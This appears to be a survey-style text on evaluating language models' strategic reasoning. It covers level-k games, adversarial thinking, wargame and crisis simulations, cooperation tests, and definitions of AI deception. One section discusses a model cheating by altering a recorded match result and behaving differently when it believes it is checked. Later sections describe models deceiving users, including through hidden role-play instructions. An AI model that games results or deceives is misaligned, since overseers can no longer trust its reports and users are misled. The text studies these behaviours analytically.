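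A model that answers 14.8 in the guessing game fits level 3. It could have worked through 50, 33.3 and 22.2, or it could have remembered a text that lists those numbers. Decades of economics papers discuss this game, so the right answer is especially weak evidence of reasoning here. Scores dropped when Kader and Lee changed the multiplier to four thirds, which fits with recall, because the numbers in that version climb towards 100, while in most published examples they fall. But people also scored low, so the upward version may just be harder.

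Teo's results show that the estimated number of reasoning steps can be misleading. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model named 44.44 at every temperature tested. That is less than one step counting from 50, but two steps counting from 100, because two thirds of 100 is 66.7 and two thirds of that is 44.4. The 3-billion-parameter model named 44.51 when compressed to eight bits per parameter and about 0.91 when compressed to four, which would correspond to about ten steps from 50. Teo calls the low figure an artefact of compression, and it is not good evidence that the four-bit version reasons more deeply.

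Written reasons can help identify a player's depth of reasoning. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) classifies human players by the messages they send to teammates. A level-1 player calculates a response without considering that others may do the same, while a level-2 player takes that into account. In one example, a level-2 player starts from 60 instead of 50 and arrives at about 26.7, which would fall between levels 1 and 2 if judged by the number alone. However, a language model could repeat a familiar explanation along with a familiar answer.

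Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested four newer models on games that make recall harder. They required each level of reasoning, up to at least level 9, to have its own action. Many games don't meet this requirement. For instance, when two players divide a pile of goods, the best response to a claim is to take whatever is left, and the best response to that is the original claim, so level 2 looks the same as level 0.

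One of the four games is new, and the other three are altered versions of known games. In the new game, five players sit in a ring and earn bonuses for choosing a number 3 below one neighbour's or 7 above the other's. Players at successive levels of reasoning choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model can't succeed by subtracting the same amount each time. In one test, the prompt described how deeply the rival reasons. In the other, the model received 30 of the rival's past moves instead. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

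| Game | Told the rival's level | Shown past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Altered 11–20 request game | 49.0% to 91.0% | 80.5% to 90.5% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54.0% to 92.5% | 10.0% to 18.0% |
| Competing claims on 20 points | 49.0% to 88.0% | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| Ring game | 41.1% to 86.7% | 55.0% to 65.6% |

The first column is good evidence that these models can carry out many steps of reasoning in unfamiliar games. Their written steps were mostly correct best responses, and their final moves matched those steps. Sonnet had the lowest accuracy in every game, mainly because it stopped one level short against rivals above level 4. The prompts switched from descriptions to numbered levels at about that point, so Sonnet may have counted the levels differently. But a prompt that includes the rival's level also reveals how far to reason, which a competitive player usually has to work out.

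The models' poor results in the second column are partly due to the scoring. Zhang and Sarkar generated the past moves with the quantal response formula, then scored the model against a rival who never makes mistakes. In the claims game, players who together ask for 20 points or less get what they asked for. If they ask for more, the lower claimant gets 80% of their claim and the other gets nothing. A level-1 rival should claim 19, so the scored answer is 18. But even at the highest precision (*λ* = 10), the formula makes that rival claim 19 less than half the time. Claiming 15 would earn nearly twice as much on average as claiming 18, but would be marked wrong.

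The same problem affects the altered request game, in which players ask for 50 to 70 and get a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly two less than the rival. Against a level-9 rival, who should ask for 52, the answer scored as correct is 50. In 64 of 80 trials, the models asked for 70, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back to level 0. But the simulated rival asks for 52 at most about three-quarters of the time, so asking for 50 earns at most about 68 on average, while asking for 70 guarantees 70. Asking for 70 was therefore the better move, though the models may have chosen it for a poor reason. Scoring each choice by its average payoff against the rival's actual mix of moves would avoid penalising models for asking for 70.

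## Adversarial thinking

Adversarial thinking means looking for exploitable weaknesses in an opponent, a plan or a set of rules. The term comes from the teaching of computer security, where defenders try to find weaknesses before attackers do.

### Thinking like a hacker

Teachers of computer security usually describe adversarial thinking as the ability to think like a hacker. Hamman and Hopkinson found this too vague to build lessons on. In *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity* (2016), they defined it as technical knowledge of computers and networks, an unconventional view of what a system could be used for, and the strategic reasoning to plan an attack and anticipate the defenders. They based these three parts on the psychologist Robert Sternberg's division of intelligence into analytical, creative and practical kinds.

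Melissa Dark's definition of adversarial thinking emphasises looking at a system's rules and thinking about how to exploit and subvert them. Fred Schneider called adversarial thinking the essence of game theory, but noted that a game specifies every action open to each player, while in security a large part of the problem is finding out which actions are possible.

Some lessons practise only one of the three parts. One exercise that Hamman and Hopkinson cite trains the unconventional view by encouraging students to cheat on an exam they could not otherwise pass. Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues (2017) tested the strategic part in *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students*. After two hours of game theory, students were significantly better at anticipating what others would do. This result doesn't show that they also got better at finding actions nobody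 had listed.

Young and Krishnamurthi (2021), in *Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking*, argue that a similar idea applies outside security, for instance to the dangers of social networks and machine learning. Because the 2016 definition includes technical knowledge, a language model trained on more text about computer networks could score higher on a test based on it without being any better at searching for weaknesses.

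### How it differs from competition and deception

A competitive player takes the rules and the opponent as given and looks for the best reply. In the game where two players each request an amount from 11 to 20, this means trying to request one less than the opponent. An adversarial thinker might also ask whether the rules require whole numbers.

Unlike deception, exploiting a weakness doesn't require a false belief. A player who notices that an opponent favours rock can play paper even if the opponent believes nothing false. A player can also bluff at the rate an equilibrium prescribes without looking for any weakness. Faking a bad habit to lure an opponent into exploiting it combines deception with adversarial thinking.

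The weakness may lie in the opponent's habits. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* describes a hide-and-seek game with a row of boxes, in which 45% of hiders chose the third box. A seeker who always opened that box would win 45% of the time, while one who searched at random would win at most 25%. Opponent modelling can estimate the 45% figure, and the adversarial step is to look for habits that put the opponent at a disadvantage.

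A player can also look for flaws in their own plan by taking the opponent's side and trying to defeat it. Backward induction can find some of these flaws, but it covers only the replies the player has thought of. In an adversarial check, the player also looks for assumptions that would ruin the plan if they were wrong, such as the assumption that a cautious rival will stay cautious.

Finally, the rules as written may differ from the rules as intended. Xu and colleagues, for example, measure cooperation by how often airlines agree on splitting a fee. A model could get a perfect score by accepting every offer, however bad, but they presumably didn't mean to count that as cooperation.

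### What exploiting a habit earns and risks

Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. A win earns one point, a loss costs one, and a tie is worth nothing. The average payoffs against this opponent are

$$E(\text{paper}) = 0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25, \quad E(\text{rock}) = 0.25 - 0.25 = 0, \quad E(\text{scissors}) = 0.25 - 0.5 = -0.25.$$

In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, a player chooses each move a third of the time and averages 0 points per round against any opponent. If the opponent plays rock 25 percentage points more often than scissors, always playing paper gains an average of 0.25 points per round, or about 25 points over 100 rounds. But it also makes the player predictable. If the opponent switches to scissors, the player loses one point per round, so each loss cancels the average gains from four rounds.

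| Strategy | Against the habit | Against the worst reply |
|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Paper two thirds, rock one third | +0.17 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |

The strategy in the middle row keeps two thirds of the gain for a third of the risk, because it drops only scissors, the move that does worst against this habit. How far to go depends on how likely the habit is to last. If the opponent keeps the habit with probability *q* and otherwise switches to scissors, always playing paper earns

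$$0.25q - (1 - q),$$

which is positive only when *q* is above 0.8.

The exploiter also needs evidence that the habit exists. A player who chooses randomly and evenly among the three moves has about an 18% chance of playing rock at least six times in twelve rounds. If the exploiter mistakes this for a habit and keeps playing paper, their average result doesn't change as long as the opponent keeps mixing evenly, but they will lose more often if the opponent notices and plays scissors more often.

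Language models have habits that a rival could exploit. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's claiming game, a fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted its later choices. Catching a bluff earns the challenger 4 points and a false accusation loses 2, so challenging gains points on average when more than a third of the challenged claims are bluffs. The first version of their paper judged models against a target bluffing rate. They checked the strategy behind that rate and found that an opponent could exploit it for about 1.05 points per round, so it was not an equilibrium.

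A tester who programs an opponent with a known habit can calculate the best reply in advance. The tester can then measure how much of the available gain a model captures, and how quickly it stops exploiting the old habit when the opponent changes.

### Wargames as a test

Wargames, which simulate a conflict between two or more sides, offer more complicated opponents. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote the 1,208 questions in *WGSR-Bench* based on battles from MiaoSuan, a wargame platform with more than 400,000 recorded games. They divide strategic reasoning into assessing the situation, modelling the opponent and choosing a policy. For each part, the table gives the range of overall scores, out of 100, among the groups of people and among the models tested.

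| Part | Questions | What the player has to do | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | 424 | Identify terrain, units and positions, and judge which side is ahead | 79.9 (one group) | 26.4 to 58.2 |
| Opponent | 420 | Infer an opponent's attitude to risk and reward from past actions, or predict actions from those attitudes | 77.9 to 85.7 | 45.9 to 49.1 |
| Policy | 364 | Choose or write a plan | 45.0 to 92.3 | 30.0 to 60.0 |

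The questions about the situation and those about predicting the opponent's next action are multiple-choice. An LLM grades each policy answer from 1 to 5 on factual accuracy, logic, use of sound principles, prediction of consequences, and clarity, and can add a point for innovation. A weighted formula converts the marks into a score out of 100.

DeepSeek R1 had the highest score of any model on the opponent part, but it recognised 84.0% of opponents who preferred long-term rewards and only 45.2% of those who preferred short-term ones. Yin and colleagues suggest that its training favoured long-term planning. A simpler possibility is that the model tended to answer "long-term" regardless of the opponent, which would raise the first score and lower the second.

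GPT-4.1 scored 60.0 on the policy part, above the average human group's 45.0, although even the least expert people clearly beat every model at judging opponents. The grading may partly explain this, because it rewards clear and complete explanations as well as good plans. The grader was a version of Qwen 2.5 VL, and a model of that name was also tested. Any favouritism was not enough to put that model first, as it scored 51.1, behind GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7.

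GPT-4.1 trailed the elite players by 33.0 points at coordinating coalitions, 33.3 in non-cooperative games and 32.7 in sequential games. These nearly equal gaps don't support Yin and colleagues' conclusion that models are especially weak at coordinating coalitions.

They also built an agent from a Zhipu model and had it fight the platform's demonstration programs in 16 scenarios. It won an average of 63% of its matches against the blue program and 19% against the red one. An advantage for one side could produce this gap regardless of how the agent reasoned.

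WGSR-Bench tests whether a player can recognise an opponent's tendencies, but it tests the rest of adversarial thinking much less. Its multiple-choice questions list the possible actions, so the player doesn't have to think of them, a task Schneider considered central to security. Only the innovation point directly rewards an unexpected idea. Different models also took each part of the benchmark, so the results can't show whether a model that reads opponents well also plans better.

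### Exploiters in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) shows exploitation over many turns more clearly. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intended action and secretly chose its actual action, which could differ from the announced one. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

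In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did. Its rivals learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four games. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won six of eight, while Claude won only two of six.

These defeats resemble the exploiter's risk in rock-paper-scissors. In one game, Claude held a large territorial lead on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated sharply and won. Claude had identified a real pattern in GPT-5.2's play but did not account for the possibility that it might change in the last turns, when a losing player has little reason to hold back.

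Gemini came closer to checking its own plan. It wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real strike, but still forecast only a nuclear threat, and the game ended in all-out nuclear war. Payne treats this as a failure to act on a danger the model had noticed. Gemini's forecast was less wrong than the outcome suggests, though, because GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which the simulation's random accident rule turned into war.

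There were few games, and Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. The results still help separate adversarial skill from aggression, since a model can escalate often without having found any weakness in its opponent. Across all the games, no model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, and the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games.

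The aggression may depend on the task. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes followed only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They suggest that the objective caused the escalation, not the models' disposition. The question remains open because they ran each version only a few times, and because their models could write any move while Payne's chose from a menu.

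### Winning through a gap in the rules

In some wargames, a language model also acts as referee and decides the outcome of each move. Matlin and Riedl (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warn that a model's wording can then determine both what a player attempts and what becomes true in the simulation. A player might win by describing a weak move persuasively to the referee, and the final score would look the same as if the player had outthought the opponent.

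Similar problems arise whenever a model can affect a test's scoring or the software that runs it. Suppose a model has to win a match against a much stronger program and finds a way to change the recorded result. Finding this flaw may show adversarial skill. If the model exploits it, the model may also have taken "win" literally and thought any method was allowed, or it may have known the method was forbidden and have a propensity to cheat.

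Changing the instructions helps separate these explanations. The table shows what to expect from three models that are all able to find the gap.

| Instruction | Able, but with no tendency to cheat | Misreads the ordinary instruction | Tends to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Look for loopholes" | Uses the gap | Uses the gap | Uses the gap |
| "Win the match" | Plays normally | Uses the gap | Uses the gap |
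| "Win by legal moves only" | Plays normally | Plays normally | May still use the gap |

The top row tests whether a model can find a way around the rules when it has permission to do so, so success is not evidence of dishonesty. The bottom row is better evidence of a propensity to cheat, though a model might obey only because it takes the explicit ban as a sign that someone is checking. Testers could examine this by varying the chance of being caught while keeping the ban the same. An attempt to hide the method would also suggest that the model knew the designers would object. Without such comparisons, the reward-hacking rates that Kumarage and colleagues report cannot separate these causes.

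A model that uses a gap may not have searched for it, and could be repeating a trick that earned rewards in training. Testers can check by closing the gap and leaving a different one open. A model that searches should sometimes find the other gap, while one that relies on the old trick will keep trying it.

Testers also need to record what a model does when it finds a weakness and doesn't exploit it. A model that reports the weakness and then plays a fair match has shown the skill that security teachers want, but if it loses, it gets no credit on a benchmark that counts only wins.

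## Cooperation and coordination

Two players can often do better together than apart, but different obstacles can stop them. In a coordination problem, their interests agree, but they may fail to match their choices. In a cooperation problem, both gain if both cooperate, but each is tempted to defect, which means taking a higher payoff at the other's expense.

Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two equally good pubs and can't contact each other. Each cell lists the model's payoff first.

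| | Friend goes to pub A | Friend goes to pub B |
|---|---|---|
| Model goes to pub A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Model goes to pub B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both ways of meeting are equilibria, so the friends can't work out which pub to choose by calculating payoffs. If they choose at random, they meet half the time. One honest message would solve the problem, and neither friend has a reason to lie.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use these payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

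| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Model defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, whatever the other player does. A message doesn't remove the incentive to defect, because a player who promises to cooperate still gains by breaking the promise.

### Matching a partner's choice

If two copies of a model share a letter preference like those Sobotka and colleagues found, they will always meet at the same pub without reasoning about each other. Testers can guard against this by pairing a model with different partners and shuffling the labels separately for each player.

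*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested models on four games of pure coordination and on 198 multiple-choice questions about those games. The questions covered understanding the environment, reasoning about a partner's mind and planning jointly. In the games, models did well when the right move depended mainly on the environment, but had trouble when they needed to consider what the partner believed or intended. Unlike agents trained by reinforcement learning, they also coped with unfamiliar partners, which makes shared habits a less likely explanation for their success. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest.

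More recently, Tewolde and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the stag in Stag Hunt. A model that predicts erratic play from its partner has a good reason to hunt a hare, so the result may reflect caution rather than a failure to find the better equilibrium. Asking the model to predict its partner's choice would help distinguish between these explanations.

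### Being able to cooperate and being willing to

The ability to cooperate includes proposing agreements that benefit both sides, understanding other players' proposals and carrying out what was agreed. Willingness is the tendency to do these things when defecting would bring a higher payoff. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) told models which disposition to adopt and had them write complete strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which helps separate ability from willingness. A model that can write an effective cooperative strategy on request has at least part of the ability, even if it defects when not told to cooperate. Failure is harder to interpret because the prompt format affected how well aggressive strategies did against cooperative ones.

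Tewolde and colleagues tested how well models propose agreements by having them design contracts that move points between players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a contract could make a lone defector pay the cooperator 2 points. Cooperating would then earn 2 points whatever the other player did, and defecting would earn 1. The models' contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did in 81% of cases in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 94% in a three-player version of Public Good. In a trust game, where one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns, most models succeeded in only 50% to 67% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 83%.

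These figures are weak evidence of whether models keep promises, because the rules enforce a contract once the players accept it. A test of promise-keeping has to let players make promises and then break them, as some settings in the Concordia contest do.

### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve mutual gains with many kinds of partner in many environments. The contest it describes used five settings played in ordinary language: friends choosing a pub together, merchants haggling over prices, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality show contestants talking before playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

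Twenty-five teams submitted agents without knowing the details of the final scenarios or the other players. In some scenarios, copies of a team's agent formed the majority, which tested whether they could keep cooperating despite a few outsiders. In others, the agent joined a majority of other players and had to adapt to their habits. The other players included naive altruists, stubborn players and players who cooperated only under certain conditions.

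The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the theoretical minimum and 1 is the maximum. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline that Smith and colleagues call the rational agent. Because the entrants knew that the contest rewarded cooperation, low scores are better evidence of inability than of unwillingness. Even so, the agents' records showed selfish decisions and distraction from the task, which Smith and colleagues often attribute to the underlying language model.

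Every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and could change only the software around it. The contest therefore compares harnesses and provides little evidence about larger or newer models. Several entrants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the final ones, which suggests they had fitted their agents too closely to the practice set.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills they expected it to require. Labels such as persuasion, negotiation and coordination were each associated with an expected score 10 to 20 percentage points lower. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the contest tests the intended skills. But the persuasion label applies to every setting except haggling, and the coordination label applies only to choosing a pub, where a low score could come from unexpected pub closures instead of the need to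 coordinate.

### Too weak to be selfish

A model can look cooperative because it is bad at pursuing its own interest. If it chooses at random in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it will cooperate half the time without any concern for the other player. As models improve, they would cooperate by accident less often, and testers might wrongly conclude that newer models had become more selfish.

GPT-4o is a likely example. Tewolde and colleagues found that it cooperated about half the time in most of their one-shot games, while newer models almost always defected. In some cases it recognised that one action was better whatever the others did, but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". It did not choose at even odds in every game, though, as it contributed only about a fifth of the time in Public Good. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates,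 GPT-4o averaged −0.13 and the other models averaged 0.09 to 0.14.

In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024), GPT-3.5 agents played a public goods game with a player who never contributed. The agents increased their own contributions, making up for the shortfall. This could be generosity, but they may also have failed to notice the free-rider, or they may have tried to keep the total up. Nobody had told them that the other player's strategy was fixed.

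A control game can show whether a model cooperates out of generosity or incompetence. The model's payoffs are the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the other player always receives 2 points, so taking the higher payoff harms nobody. In both games, the tester tells the model that the other player has already cooperated, to rule out cooperation based on a prediction that the other player will make the same choice.

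| Type of model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Control game |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only its own points | Takes 3 points | Takes 3 points |
| Cares enough about the other player | Takes 2 points | Takes 3 points |
| Chooses at random | Takes either | Takes either |
| Always picks the first option | Depends on the order | Depends on the order |

Only the generous model changes its choice between the games for a reason involving the other player. The tester should also shuffle the order and names of the options over many trials. A model that fails the control game may still be generous, but its choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma are poor evidence of generosity.

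### When cooperation pays

Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked stronger reasoning to less cooperation. In their own one-shot games, however, newer models defected consistently whether or not they used step-by-step reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, defected in both modes. The increase in defection therefore can't be due only to reasoning at the time of the choice, although the researchers speculate that training on reasoning texts may have affected ordinary models too.

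They then changed the games so that even a selfish player could benefit from cooperating. In one version, the same players meet repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. Let *δ* be that chance. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, the expected totals are

$$\text{always cooperate: } \frac{2}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{always defect: } 3+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

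Cooperation earns more when *δ* is above one half. At 80%, it earns 10 points and defection earns 7.

Other versions gave players new partners each round and information about those partners' histories, let players hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, or let them agree to contracts. The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that six model set-ups achieved across four games. The last column shows the share after a simulation in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others.

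| Version | Equal mix of models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, their own past shown | 32% | Not calculated |
| New partners, longer chain of pasts shown | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Models that nearly always defect in a one-shot game can therefore cooperate when the rules make it worthwhile. This is strong evidence against a general inability to cooperate. It doesn't show that the models care about their partners, because the rules were designed to get even selfish players to cooperate.

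The reputation results also don't fit a simple account in which models calculate carefully. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. They also cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, although this should weaken the incentive to build a good reputation. The difference between the two reputation versions is less informative because it is small compared with the variation across games.

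The forum post *LLMs play prisoner’s Dilemma* reports about 10,000 repeated games among more than 100 models, in which larger models defected less than smaller ones in the same series. This is compatible with the link between stronger models and defection, because a model that gets better at pursuing its own interest should defect more in one-shot games and may cooperate more in repeated ones.

Models of similar competence can also differ in disposition. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, many of them repeated. As the title indicates, the models became more alike in competitive play but not in cooperation, so a high score for competitive play is a poor guide to how a model will treat a partner.

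### Playing against a copy

A model that cooperates when told the other player is a copy of itself might favour its own kind, or it might expect the copy to make the same choice. If it expects the same choice, its options seem to be that both players cooperate and get 2 points each, or both defect and get 1 point each.

Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, tested whether models cooperate with copies of themselves because they recognise themselves or because they expect matching choices. Across seven models and more than 200,000 decisions, models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. The apparent effect of self-recognition therefore came from the expectation of matching choices. A test that only tells a model it is facing a copy can't show this, because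 it changes both the partner's identity and the expected correlation.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, instead gave models a similarity score from 0% to 100%. Some models treated the score as the probability *b* that the other player would make the same choice. If a player who doesn't match is expected to defect, cooperating earns 2*b* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is better when *b* is above 50%. If a player who doesn't match is expected to do the opposite, defecting earns

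$$b + 3(1-b) = 3-2b,$$

and cooperation is better only when *b* is above 75%. The models' written reasoning included both assumptions, although the first was much more common.

Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting between 60% and 80%. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a similarity score of 80%, but never at higher scores. This pattern disappeared when the prompt attributed the score to a named test. Each rate comes from only ten trials, so small differences mean little.

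GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. It tended to reason that its choice could not affect the other player's, which makes defection better whatever the other player does. This follows causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by what it causes. Evidential decision theory also considers what the choice indicates about other players' choices, so it recommends cooperating with a close enough copy. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, so defecting against a copy is not clearly a mistake.

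Training can also change which of these theories a model prefers. The forum post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports such a shift after reinforcement learning on games in which the model plays against copies of itself. A cooperation score from these games may therefore partly measure how a model treats correlated choices.

Models can also cooperate in response to meaningless evidence that they are similar. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more at high similarity scores even when the prompt said the scores came from random coin tosses or dice rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly identified these scores as noise, but when the score was 100%, they still cooperated in about 25% and 67% of trials, respectively.

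In another experiment, Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity from how often models gave the same answers on a very hard exam, and the models achieved only about 2% of the possible gain from cooperation. They achieved 62% when they judged their own similarity after reading each other's answers and explanations on the same exam. Whether the models seemed cooperative therefore depended on how similarity was measured.

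### What a defection can mean

A model that always defects in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma may have correctly worked out which action earns it the most points, may give little weight to the other player's payoff, or may be following its instructions. These explanations can all be true at once, and a cooperation rate of 0% doesn't show which ones are.

Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, so a model that cooperates in a one-shot game is either making a mistake or disobeying, unless it expects its choice to match the other player's. Their finding that newer models defect is therefore good evidence that the models can identify the higher-scoring action and follow the instruction, but very weak evidence that they are selfish.

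Even without an instruction, defection doesn't mean that a player has no concern for others. If a player values each point for the other player at *w* times a point of its own, cooperating changes the value of the outcome by

$$2w - 1.$$

This is positive only when *w* is above one half. A player who values the other's points at 40% of its own will defect every time, just like one who gives them no weight.

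Testers can vary the goal while keeping the payoffs the same. If a model defects when told to maximise its own points and cooperates when told to maximise the total, it understands the game and can follow either goal. Its choice when the prompt states no goal is then better evidence of its disposition, though still imperfect, because a model may assume that any game with points is about scoring as many as possible.

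Za and colleagues found that an instruction to be "rational" made some model families cooperate more and others less. One possible reason is that some models interpret it as advice to defect, while others interpret it as advice to consider what similar players will do.

In repeated games, selfish players can have good reasons to cooperate. The prompt in *The Memory Curse* (2026) gives a 99% chance of another round and instructs the model to maximise its long-run total. A model that cooperates under this prompt may be generous, or selfish but patient. Telling it which round is the last would help distinguish the two, since even a patient selfish player has no reason to cooperate in that round.

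A cooperation rate of 50% is ambiguous because the model might choose randomly, cooperate only with reliable partners, or cooperate for the first half of a game and then defect. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (2026) addresses this by inferring strategies from play. It found that the models did well on many tasks but none was fully consistent across all of them, so a model's average rate on one task may not carry over to the next. Software that misreads replies can also distort the rate by recording defections that the model never chose.

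Combining cooperation with other traits in one score can make measurement problems worse. Xu and colleagues, for example, counted every betrayal in the Prisoner's Dilemma as rational but rewarded cooperation elsewhere. Za and colleagues took a more useful approach by using a model's choices in 5 to 10 scenarios to predict its behaviour in new ones. Their predictions explained about half of the variation on average, and up to 70%.

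## Deception and bluffing

Deception means causing a false belief in another agent because the false belief serves a goal. A player who promises to cooperate and then defects makes the same moves whether or not it was deceiving its partner. It was deceiving its partner if it never meant to keep the promise and made it to win trust. If it meant the promise and later changed its mind, it broke its word but did not lie.

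### Mistakes, silence, role-play and bluffs

Suppose a model is selling a used car with worn brakes. If an incorrect inspection report leads it to say the brakes are fine, it has made an error. If it has accurate information about the brakes but doesn't mention the wear, the omission can deceive, because buyers tend to assume that a seller would disclose such a fault. Withholding the lowest price it would accept doesn't mislead buyers, because they expect sellers to hide that price and so draw no false conclusion.

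If a user asks the model to play a crooked car dealer in a comedy sketch, its lies deceive nobody, because the user knows they are part of the act. The same lies would be harmful if a hidden instruction told the model to play the dealer with real customers, who wouldn't know it was playing a role.

Bluffing is harder to classify. A poker player who bets with the worst card usually hopes the opponent will think it is strong, so a bluff can be deception in the sense used here. But the rules allow bluffing, and the opponent agreed to play by them. A test of skill can count bluffs as deception, but a test of honesty should count them separately.

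### Does deception need intent?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, no definition of lying is universally accepted. The entry cites a dictionary that defines lying as saying something false in order to deceive. Deception doesn't require a false statement. In a double bluff, a player tells the truth because they expect the opponent to disbelieve them.

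Some researchers look for intent in a model's written reasoning. Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, require that reasoning to include an acknowledgment of the truth, a decision to depart from it, and an explanation of how doing so serves the goal. This standard makes false alarms less likely, but it cannot identify deception by a model that writes no reasoning. The written reasoning can also differ from the process that produced the answer.

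*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines intent and belief through behaviour. A sender deceives a receiver about a claim if the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver falsely believes the claim, and the sender does not believe it. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though the claim were true. A sender who has no idea whether the claim is true can therefore still deceive.

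Other definitions leave out intent. The 2025 survey *AI Deception* bases its definition on studies of animal signals. A harmless hoverfly that looks like a wasp benefits when birds avoid it, whatever the fly intends. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's and acts reasonably on it, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. In an earlier survey with the same main title, Park and colleagues argue that researchers can identify deceptive behaviour even if AI systems have no beliefs or goals in the strict sense.

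The table applies the two basic approaches to the car seller.

| What the seller does | Definition requiring intent | Definition requiring a false belief that benefits the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a mistake in the inspection report | Not deception | Deception, unless the sender must also know better |
| Praises every car, because training rewarded sales | Probably not deception | Deception, if the praise misleads buyers |
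| Lies about the brakes to make the sale | Deception | Deception |
| Lies to spare the buyer's feelings and gains nothing | Deception | Not deception |

A definition of deception that doesn't require intent can include lucky errors, such as an invented reference that happens to impress a user and earn the model a good rating. To exclude such cases, the 2025 survey lists three signs of a strategy: the false signal becomes more likely as the reward for it increases, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver does. A tester can check the first sign by changing the reward for lying while keeping the facts the same. People who require intent would want to run the same experiment, so the two camps disagree more about definitions than about testing.

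Knowing a model's intent still helps predict what it will do next. If buyers stop trusting praise, a seller that reasons about their beliefs may find another way to mislead them, while one that only learned to praise cars will probably keep doing so.

### What models mislead about, and how

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception broadly as any output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs. This includes hallucinations (false content that a model generates without any strategy), which the 2025 survey excludes. The paper classifies misleading outputs along three dimensions.

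Shi and colleagues first distinguish cases of deception by how far a goal drives the output. In their example, a model tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence, it may have learned in training that users reward agreement, or it may choose the claim to keep the user engaged. Shi and colleagues call the first two cases behavioural deception and the third strategic deception. To call a case strategic, they require evidence that the system has an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects the output for that reason.

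The second dimension is what the model misleads about. Shi and colleagues identify seven objects, the last two of which apply only to strategic deception.

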